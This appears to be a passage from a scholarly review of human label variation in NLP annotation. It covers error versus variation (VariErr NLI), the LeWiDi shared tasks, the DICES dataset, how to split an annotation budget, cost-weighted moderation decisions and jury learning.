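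She also holds a more moderate view of truth than Aroyo and Welty, who claim that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative. She writes that a single right answer makes sense where people largely agree, as on whether an image contains a bird or what the capital of Italy is. Slides for a keynote by Plank (2022) include the blunter line "Accept there is no ground truth" as a lead-in to modelling methods, but her paper does not defend such a sweeping claim, and the evidence for human label variation doesn't require it.

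Perhaps the most useful part of Barbara Plank's 2022 paper on human label variation was a public repository of datasets with un-aggregated labels, which she invited others to extend. She had found little overlap between research on subjective tasks, on entailment, and on language and vision together. A shared list of datasets made it easier to test a method from one area on data from another.

### Which disagreements count as variation

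Plank's definition depends heavily on the word "plausible", and she says that distinguishing errors from useful variation is an important challenge. Uma and colleagues had already sorted the causes of disagreement into five kinds.

Some disagreements come from errors by annotators or the software they use. In a project on what phrases refer to, the software gave people the phrase "most of all by her grandmother" to classify, which doesn't refer to anything, and their answers conflicted. Other disagreements come from overlapping labels. The remaining three causes are ambiguity, where the text supports several clear readings; difficulty, where the right reading is hard to determine; and subjectivity, where people apply different standards, for example about what is sexist.

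Difficult items are a problem for Plank's definition. In one entailment item, the premise is that Britney Spears is marrying a dancer whose girlfriend is pregnant. Annotators split almost evenly over whether it follows that Spears is pregnant, which it doesn't. This split could count as human label variation, because Plank includes annotators' uncertainty as a source. But she avoided the word "disagreement" because two views might both hold, and here only one can. The blurry photographs in CIFAR-10H raise a similar problem, since some people may mistake a cat for a deer.

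Such disagreement can still be worth keeping, even when only one answer is true, because a model that learns from it may become less confident about images that people can't make out. This supports the modest claim in Aroyo and Welty's early papers without relying on perspectivism. None of the survey's six datasets covers subjective disagreement, so its experiments can't show which methods would work best for hate speech, the perspectivists' favourite case.

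### Asking annotators to check themselves

In *VariErr NLI* (2024), Weber-Genzel, Peng, Plank and colleagues tried to separate errors from variation directly. Four trained annotators labeled 500 sentence pairs by whether the second sentence was true given the first, false, or neither. They could choose more than one label and wrote a one-sentence reason for each. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and reasons without names, including their own, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it judged their own reason to make sense.

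According to the first sentence of one pair, newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and according to the second, they can cost as much as $5. One annotator labeled the second sentence false because the text gives a price in cents, but later rejected that reason. Two of the other annotators found the reason sensible. The label is therefore an error according to the annotator who gave it, but acceptable to those two colleagues.

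The annotators confirmed 1,712 of their 1,933 answers, or 89 percent. Counting each label once per item, 129 of the 878 labels were errors. Agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa, was 0.35 at first. It rose to 0.50 without the answers that annotators had rejected themselves, and to 0.69 when the majority of the other annotators decided which to remove. The last figure results partly from the method, because removing the labels that others reject leaves the ones they accept. Some variation remained. Items had 1.76 different labels on average before the review, 1.50 after annotators had checked their own work, and 1.28 when the other annotators decided.

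The annotators themselves judged that many apparent differences of interpretation were mistakes and that many were not. The proportions won't carry over to ordinary datasets, because the team chose its items from pairs whose original labels conflicted. The definition of error also has a drawback, because it counts errors against careful annotators who reconsider but not against stubborn ones.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues then tested ways of finding the errors automatically. They ranked the labels from most to least suspect and scored each ranking on average precision, which is high when the errors come near the top. Random order scored 14.7 out of 100. Ranking labels by how many of 100 crowd workers had chosen them scored 32.5, and ranking them by the other trained annotators' approval scored 46.5. A few trained people did better than a large crowd, which supports the fifth of Aroyo and Welty's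 myths, that experts are better. But the trained annotators had read the reasons and the crowd had not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. GPT-4, which was also given the reasons, scored 31.3, but it is a 2023 model and a poor guide to what current models could do.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) later used the same data in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* to test whether annotators share one truth or each have their own. They analysed whether annotators accepted each other's reasons. If annotators share one truth, most of the variation should come from items that are hard for everybody; if each has their own, more should come from differences between people and from pairs who regularly accept or reject each other's reasoning. The estimated variance was 1.16 for the person judging, 0.94 for the item, 0.23 for the pair and 0.02 for the person who gave the label.

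Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the task better, but their figures look more mixed to me, at least under a strict application of the test, because items account for four times as much variance as pairs.

The largest figure shows only that some judges were stricter than others, which could happen even if they all believed in the same right answer. Chew and colleagues call such patterns evidence rather than proof, since two annotators may agree because they share a bad shortcut.

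Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, found that the four annotators had recognisable habits. A program identified the annotator from a single label and reason about 57 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. When it used the average of 50 labels and reasons, it was right 96 percent of the time. But the program could draw on the annotators' writing style as well as their judgments, and an annotator can make the same mistake consistently.

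The line between error and variation is harder to draw in a task that Yung, Ignatev and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition*, studied. Crowd workers picked a connecting word to fit between two sentences, which showed how they thought the sentences were related. The team examined 300 labels by hand, from three annotators on 100 items:

| Judgment on the label | Share of labels |
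|---|---|
| Matches at least one other annotator's | 35% |
| Differs because the passage is ambiguous | 31% |
| Differs because of complex sentences or missed cues | 15% |
| Error | 11% |
| Differs because of the task's design | 8% |

About half of the labels that matched nobody else's reflected ambiguity, and a sixth were plain errors. The other categories are less clear-cut. One annotator chose a temporal relation, apparently because the second sentence began "After what happened", although those words connect events within that sentence. The team attributed this to sentence complexity, but it could just as well be a mistake. Other annotators seem to have chosen "no relation" whenever a passage was too hard. Yung and colleagues accept that ambiguity may blur the boundary.

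This inconsistency also limits strong perspectivism. A model built to predict each annotator's labels reached an F1 of .75 with five broad relations but only .23 with 17 finer ones. On the finer set, its F1 was .24 for annotators who usually sided with the majority and .14 for those who often did not, the people perspectivists most want to represent. The model was built on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, so a newer one might do better, but no model can learn annotators' points of view from labels they picked because they were stuck.

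### Whether detailed guidelines help

Clearer instructions might have prevented some of these disagreements. Aroyo and Welty had called faith in detailed guidelines their third myth, because such guidelines push annotators into choices they do not believe. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022) argue that whether guidelines should try to prevent disagreement depends on what the data are for. Descriptive annotation encourages annotators to give their own views, so that the dataset records the range of beliefs. Prescriptive annotation has them apply one belief spelled out in the guidelines, so that a model can apply it to new cases.

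*On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) gives content moderation as a case for the prescriptive approach. A platform with a written rule needs its moderators to apply the rule, whatever they think of it. The guidelines are then meant to override the moderators' beliefs, so Aroyo and Welty's complaint no longer counts against them. The complaint still applies when a project presents the resulting agreement as proof that the text has only one natural reading. Perspectivists can also still ask whose opinion a model relies on, though it is now the opinion of whoever wrote the guidelines.

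Whether better instructions would remove a disagreement depends on its cause. The eight categories in LabelMe, the collection of scene photographs, include "inside city", "street" and "tall building", which can all describe one picture. The majority label was "inside city" for 26 percent of the images with the gold label "street". When Uma and colleagues merged the eight categories into three, the accuracy of the majority label rose from 77 to 95 percent. Merging was bound to raise accuracy, because any confusion within a merged group then counts as correct. But the size of the gain shows that nearly four fifths of the apparent mistakes were confusions between overlapping categories, so they had more to do with the choice of categories than with the photographs or the annotators.

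That supports fixing a bad list of labels, as did the confusion over "cause" and "side effect" in Aroyo and Welty's example. It doesn't show that longer guidelines help, since nobody lengthened them. Merging labels also loses detail, so a model trained on the merged data can't learn to tell a street from a tall building. Letting annotators choose several labels, as CrowdTruth did for medical sentences, would handle the overlap and keep the detail.

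Part-of-speech tagging suggests the opposite. According to Uma and colleagues, Plank's 2014 study found that increasingly detailed guidelines did not eliminate the hard cases. The study's own annotations are limited evidence for this, because the annotators had no guidelines for those cases. Linguists who knew the subject well also disagreed about them, which is stronger evidence. If a guideline classified "social" in "social media" as an adjective, annotators could label it consistently. That may be all the developer of a tagger needs, but the linguists would have no more reason to agree than before.

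## Shared tasks, annotation costs and single decisions, 2023 to 2026

LeWiDi (Learning With Disagreements) is a series of competitions meant to give researchers shared data and an agreed way to score models that learn from disagreement. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, report that more than 100 teams downloaded the first benchmark in 2021 but few competed, perhaps because the baselines were hard to beat and the tasks required skill with images as well as text. The 2023 edition used only text and focused on subjective judgments, such as whether a post is misogynistic. Thirty teams submitted predictions that year, and 15 did in 2025. The 2025 edition took place at NLPerspectives, a workshop series that began in 2022 and held its fifth meeting, the *5th Workshop on Perspectivist Approaches to NLP* (2026), in May 2026.

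Researchers in this community credit Aroyo and Welty more for an idea than for a method. Leonardelli and colleagues cite the 2015 article in a list of ten works, starting with Poesio and Artstein, that reject the idea of a single correct interpretation. They also mention a later CrowdTruth corpus but take none of their scoring measures from CrowdTruth. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works, Xu and Jurgens (2026) give the article a larger role, as an early critique on which Cabitza and colleagues built. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) do the same in *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse*, and they score their own models with LeWiDi's measures.

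### Predicting a group and predicting its members

LeWiDi 2025 used four datasets. In the sarcasm data, four to six people rated each of 7,036 replies from 1 to 6. In the irony data, 506 annotators judged whether each of 18,778 replies in nine languages was ironic, with about five annotators per reply. The other two datasets have 500 items each and only four annotators. In one, annotators rated how close two questions are in meaning, from −5 to 5. The other consists of the entailment labels from VariErr NLI before the annotators reviewed them.

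Teams could predict the distribution of answers to each item, the answer of each annotator, or both. For distributions over categories, the organisers replaced cross-entropy, which earlier work had found to behave oddly, with the Manhattan distance:

distance = Σ |p(c) − q(c)|

As in cross-entropy, p(c) is the share of annotators who chose label c, and q(c) is the share the model predicted. The Manhattan distance is too crude for rating scales. In one sarcasm item, Steve says "hi!" and the reply is "hi". Two annotators rated the reply 1, one rated it 2 and one rated it 3. The Manhattan distance is 2 whether a model predicts that everyone will choose 4 or that everyone will choose 6. The organisers therefore used the Wasserstein distance for scales, which measures how far, on average, the predicted votes would have to move to match the annotators' votes. It is 2.25 for the prediction of 4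 and 4.25 for the prediction of 6.

For individual annotators, the score is the share of wrong predictions or, for ratings on a scale, the average error as a fraction of the scale's range. The table lists the score for distributions first, then the score for individuals. Lower is better for both, and scores can be compared only within a row.

| Dataset | Opt-ICL | DeMeVa | twinhter | Most frequent answer |
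|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 0.746 / 0.156 | 0.792 / 0.172 | 0.835 / 0.228 | 1.170 / 0.239 |
| Irony | 0.422 / 0.289 | 0.469 / 0.300 | 0.447 / 0.319 | 0.518 / 0.316 |
| Paraphrase | 1.200 / 0.119 | 1.120 / 0.134 | 0.983 / 0.080 | 3.231 / 0.362 |
| Entailment | 0.449 / 0.270 | 0.382 / 0.228 | 0.233 / 0.124 | 0.595 / 0.345 |

Opt-ICL came first overall on both tasks. Its developers trained a large language model on more than 40 datasets rich in disagreement, then on each competition dataset, and included as many of an annotator's past answers as would fit in the prompt. Those past answers brought large gains, while demographic information about the annotators added almost nothing. DeMeVa also gave a language model examples of each annotator's past answers. The twinhter team trained a smaller BERT-based model on pairs of texts and annotators, and did best on the two datasets with four annotators.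 All three teams first predicted individual annotators' answers, then used those predictions to calculate the distribution.

The irony results are discouraging for strong perspectivism. The best system was right about 71 percent of the time, while always giving the most frequent answer is right about 68 percent of the time. No other system was significantly better than this constant guess, even though the training data included answers from every annotator in the test data.

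Predictions were much better on the paraphrase and entailment data. Annotators had written a reason for each label in these datasets, and all three leading systems used the reasons. A reason often reveals its label, so these scores would mean less for any system that also saw the reasons for the test items.

Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2025), in *NLP-ResTeam at LeWiDi-2025*, compared five models that use information about annotators and found that the ranking depended on the measure. Even on a single measure, no model was consistently best across the four datasets. The 2021 survey had found a similar reversal between hard and soft evaluation. But the official rankings were steadier, with the same four teams leading both tasks in the same order. Sarumi and colleagues' own entry ranked below the most-frequent-answer baseline in both tasks. Models that hardly improve on a trivial guess can easily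 change places, but a clearly better model may lead on most sensible measures.

### What 15,000 labels can buy

Suppose a project can pay for 15,000 labels. It could have 15 annotators label each of 1,000 items, in line with the 15 to 20 that Aroyo and Welty suggested in 2015, or have 3 annotators label each of 5,000. Suppose also that 40 percent of people would call a certain post harmful. The standard error, which is the typical gap between the share in a sample and the true share, is

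standard error = √(p(1 − p) / K)

where p is the true share and K is the number of annotators. It is √(0.24/15), or 0.13, with 15 annotators and √(0.24/3), or 0.28, with 3. Three annotators will also all agree 28 percent of the time, which makes the post look uncontested. Fifteen almost never will.

The larger collection is better, however, for estimating how often people call posts harmful overall. Suppose the share of people who call a post harmful averages 40 percent across posts, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The standard error of the overall estimate is then about 1 percentage point with 1,000 posts and 0.5 with 5,000, because extra votes on the same posts add no information about other posts.

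Small groups of annotators also make LeWiDi's scores harder to interpret. On an irony item that truly splits people 40 to 60, a perfect model would predict those shares. Its Manhattan distance would still average 0.33 from the answers of five annotators and 0.20 from those of 15. Some of the winning score of 0.422 is therefore probably sampling error that no model could remove.

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) used far more than 15 annotators per item. The items were conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. In one part of the dataset, 173 annotators from the United States and India labelled 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 annotators for each. In the other, 123 Americans each labelled all 350 conversations. The team later removed 19 of these annotators for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation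 the same label, leaving 104.

Unlike Aroyo's early experiments, DICES is designed to compare groups of people, and the team recruited annotators for a balance of age and ethnicity. But the 104 American annotators include only 13 to 25 people from each racial or ethnic group, and adding more conversations to the dataset would not make these groups larger. The comparisons also depend on how agreement is measured. Latine annotators agreed with one another most by a standard reliability statistic, but White annotators agreed most by the share who chose the most popular answer.

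Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that such data are expensive. The 123 Americans produced 43,050 sets of answers about conversations drawn from a collection of about 8,000. Covering the whole collection with three annotators per conversation would have taken about 19,000 fewer sets of answers. Reuse spreads the cost, though. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models simulate human answers, includes the 990 conversations.

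Welty, Christopher Homan and colleagues have studied how to divide an annotation budget between items and answers per item so that a comparison of two models is as repeatable as possible. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) used seven datasets and found that collecting as many as 100 answers per item can be the best use of a fixed budget. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to five datasets with categorical labels. It found that adding annotators per item usually helped more than adding items, and that a total of 1,000 labels or fewer could be enough if each item had more than 10.

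These simulations treated the answers to each item as independent, although the same people usually label many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, corrected this by resampling real annotators along with their habits. Their ideal model A answers like another sample of the same annotators. Model B does the same, except that the team randomly changes some of its answers, 30 percent in the main results. They then look for the smallest budget at which a statistical test shows that A is better:

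| Dataset | What the test compares | Smallest budget | Annotators per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, 350 conversations | Most popular answer | 5,000 | 40 |
| DICES, 350 conversations | Distribution of answers | 1,000 | 100 |
| Toxic comments | Most popular answer | 2,500 | 1 |
| Toxic comments | Distribution of answers | 1,000 | 20 |

With 100 annotators per item, a budget of 1,000 labels covers only ten conversations. That is enough in the simulation because model B's errors are random, but real models tend to fail on particular kinds of input, and ten conversations would miss most of them. The correction for annotators' habits matters more in practice. In the toxic comments data, the same people labelled each batch of 20 comments, and accounting for this raised the budget for comparing the most popular answers from 500 labels to 2,500. The estimates of 0.010 and 0.005 above would also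 be too optimistic for a project that reuses its annotators.

For the toxic comments, one annotator per comment was best for comparing the most popular answers, which also supports the case against collecting many labels. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports a similar result for machine translation, where system rankings were more stable when annotators rated each document once than when they rated half as many documents twice. The study had only three ratings per item, so it doesn't show the effect of collecting 15.

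A model can also learn a distribution without seeing several labels for any one item. If 1,000 similar posts have one label each and 40 percent of the labels are "harmful", the model can learn to predict 40 percent. One label per item can also be enough for testing with cross-entropy, because the average over many items with one randomly chosen annotator each approaches the average with 15 annotators each. This is not true of the Manhattan distance. Fifteen labels per item would then be a poor use of money, especially if most items are easy and annotators give them the same label.

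This is a strong argument when the aim is to train a model or to rank models by average performance. It doesn't help someone who needs to know whether a particular post is contested, or whether two groups disagree about it. A cheaper design would collect three labels for every item and buy more only where they conflict. But where annotators split 40 to 60 on an item, the three labels would happen to agree 28 percent of the time, and the design would miss the disagreement.

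### When someone has to decide

A moderator must leave a post up or take it down, a doctor must treat a patient or not, and a court must reach a verdict. Even a perfect prediction of how people would vote doesn't determine what they should decide.

Suppose that 6 of 15 annotators call a post harmful. A majority rule keeps it. But suppose the platform considers it three times as bad to leave up a harmful post as to remove a harmless one. If p is the probability that the post is harmful, the platform should remove it when

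3 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

which means when p is above 25 percent. Taking the vote share of 40 percent as that probability, keeping the post has an expected cost of 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 and removing it has an expected cost of 0.6, so the post goes.

A dataset of majority labels isn't enough for this calculation, because it gives the same label to a post with 6 votes out of 15 as to a post with none. Information about how serious each kind of error is has to come from outside the data. In a keynote at the 2026 NLPerspectives workshop, Cabitza used medical diagnosis as an example and suggested asking a system's future users which errors they could tolerate and when they would rather not use AI at all.

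The calculation also treats the share of "harmful" votes as the probability that the post is harmful, but the two can differ greatly. Suppose a post is equally likely to be harmful or harmless before anyone votes, and each annotator independently answers correctly 70 percent of the time. Six votes for "harmful" and nine against then give odds of (0.3/0.7)³, or a probability of about 7 percent, and the post stays up. Real annotators share blind spots, so 7 percent is too low, but the votes alone don't justify using the 40 percent vote share instead. Some votes may also be unstable. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which annotators answered inconsistently about a quarter of the time across four tasks.

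In *What Does Perspectivism Mean?*, Valette (2024) makes a more general form of this objection, arguing that perspectivists mistake sincerity for truth. Six people may sincerely find a post harmful, but their agreement doesn't by itself show that it is. Valette criticises Aroyo and Welty for calling their approach a "new theory of truth", and points out that only the first of their seven myths is about truth. The distinction between sincerity and truth is a good one, but CrowdTruth doesn't depend on a new theory of truth. Valette's comparison of perspectivism with the relativism behind post-truth politics is less fair, since Valette also grants that perspectivists don't claim to offer alternative scientific truths.

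### Whose judgment counts

Annotators who agree on what a post says and who might see it sometimes still disagree about whether it is harmful, because their values differ. There may be no underlying fact to estimate from their votes, so the platform has to choose whose judgment counts. If it uses a majority vote, it is choosing the judgment of whoever happened to label the data.

Mitchell Gordon and colleagues' jury learning (2022) makes the choice of whose judgments count explicit. According to *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026), a model learns to predict each annotator's label from the text, the annotator's identity and demographic details. The person using the system decides which groups to include and in what proportions. The system then samples juries with that composition and combines their predicted votes.

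Suppose 5 of the 15 annotators belong to the group the post is about. Four of them call it harmful, as do 2 of the other 10. The expected share of jury votes for "harmful" is 26 percent if the jury matches a population in which the group makes up 10 percent, 50 percent if half the jurors come from the group, and 80 percent if all of them do. The annotators' judgments are the same in each case, and no formula can determine which jury is right. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) report in *The Consensus Trap* that changing the jury's composition altered 14 percent of toxicity decisions in Gordon and colleagues' work.

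Jury learning works only if the model can predict how people in each group would vote, including people who never labelled anything, and the evidence on this is mixed. Zhang and Çöltekin predicted individual hate speech labels with an F1 of .725 using combinations of attributes such as age, race, education and politics. A model with a separate output for each annotator and no demographic information scored .608. But a long list of attributes can come close to identifying one person, and the same annotators appeared in the training and test data. Part of the gain may come from learning individuals' habits, which would fit the Opt-ICL result that demographics add little once a model has someone's past answers.

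Valette thinks the work itself is the more serious ethical problem. Annotation is repetitive, badly paid and sometimes distressing, and preserving each annotator's opinion changes none of this. If 15 annotators label a set of hateful posts instead of 3, five times as many people have to read each post. Annotators may also disagree because they are tired or hurried rather than because their perspectives differ. Valette would rely more on analysis by specialists and on texts that already have a label, such as reviews with star ratings. Valette also proposes collecting everything written by a known author of hate speech, which would spare annotators but label that author's harmless posts as hateful.

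In a review of 346 papers from 2020 to 2025, Munir and colleagues raise a problem that affects every method discussed here. Annotators who fear losing pay may guess what the client wants instead of saying what they think. Their dissent is then never recorded, so choosing a different jury or keeping every label can't recover it. Munir and colleagues share the perspectivists' objections to majority voting, but they also discuss deliberation, in which annotators explain their reasons to one another before settling on a label. Deliberation can produce the single answer a moderator needs, although perspectivists worry that dominant members of the group will prevail.

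The review is better evidence that these problems occur than of how common they are. Its search terms included "epistemic justice" and "perspectivis*", which favour papers critical of standard practice. Only 55 of the 346 papers came from ACL and NeurIPS, the two venues in the review most concerned with building language and machine learning systems. More than half came from CHI and CSCW, conferences on how people use computers.
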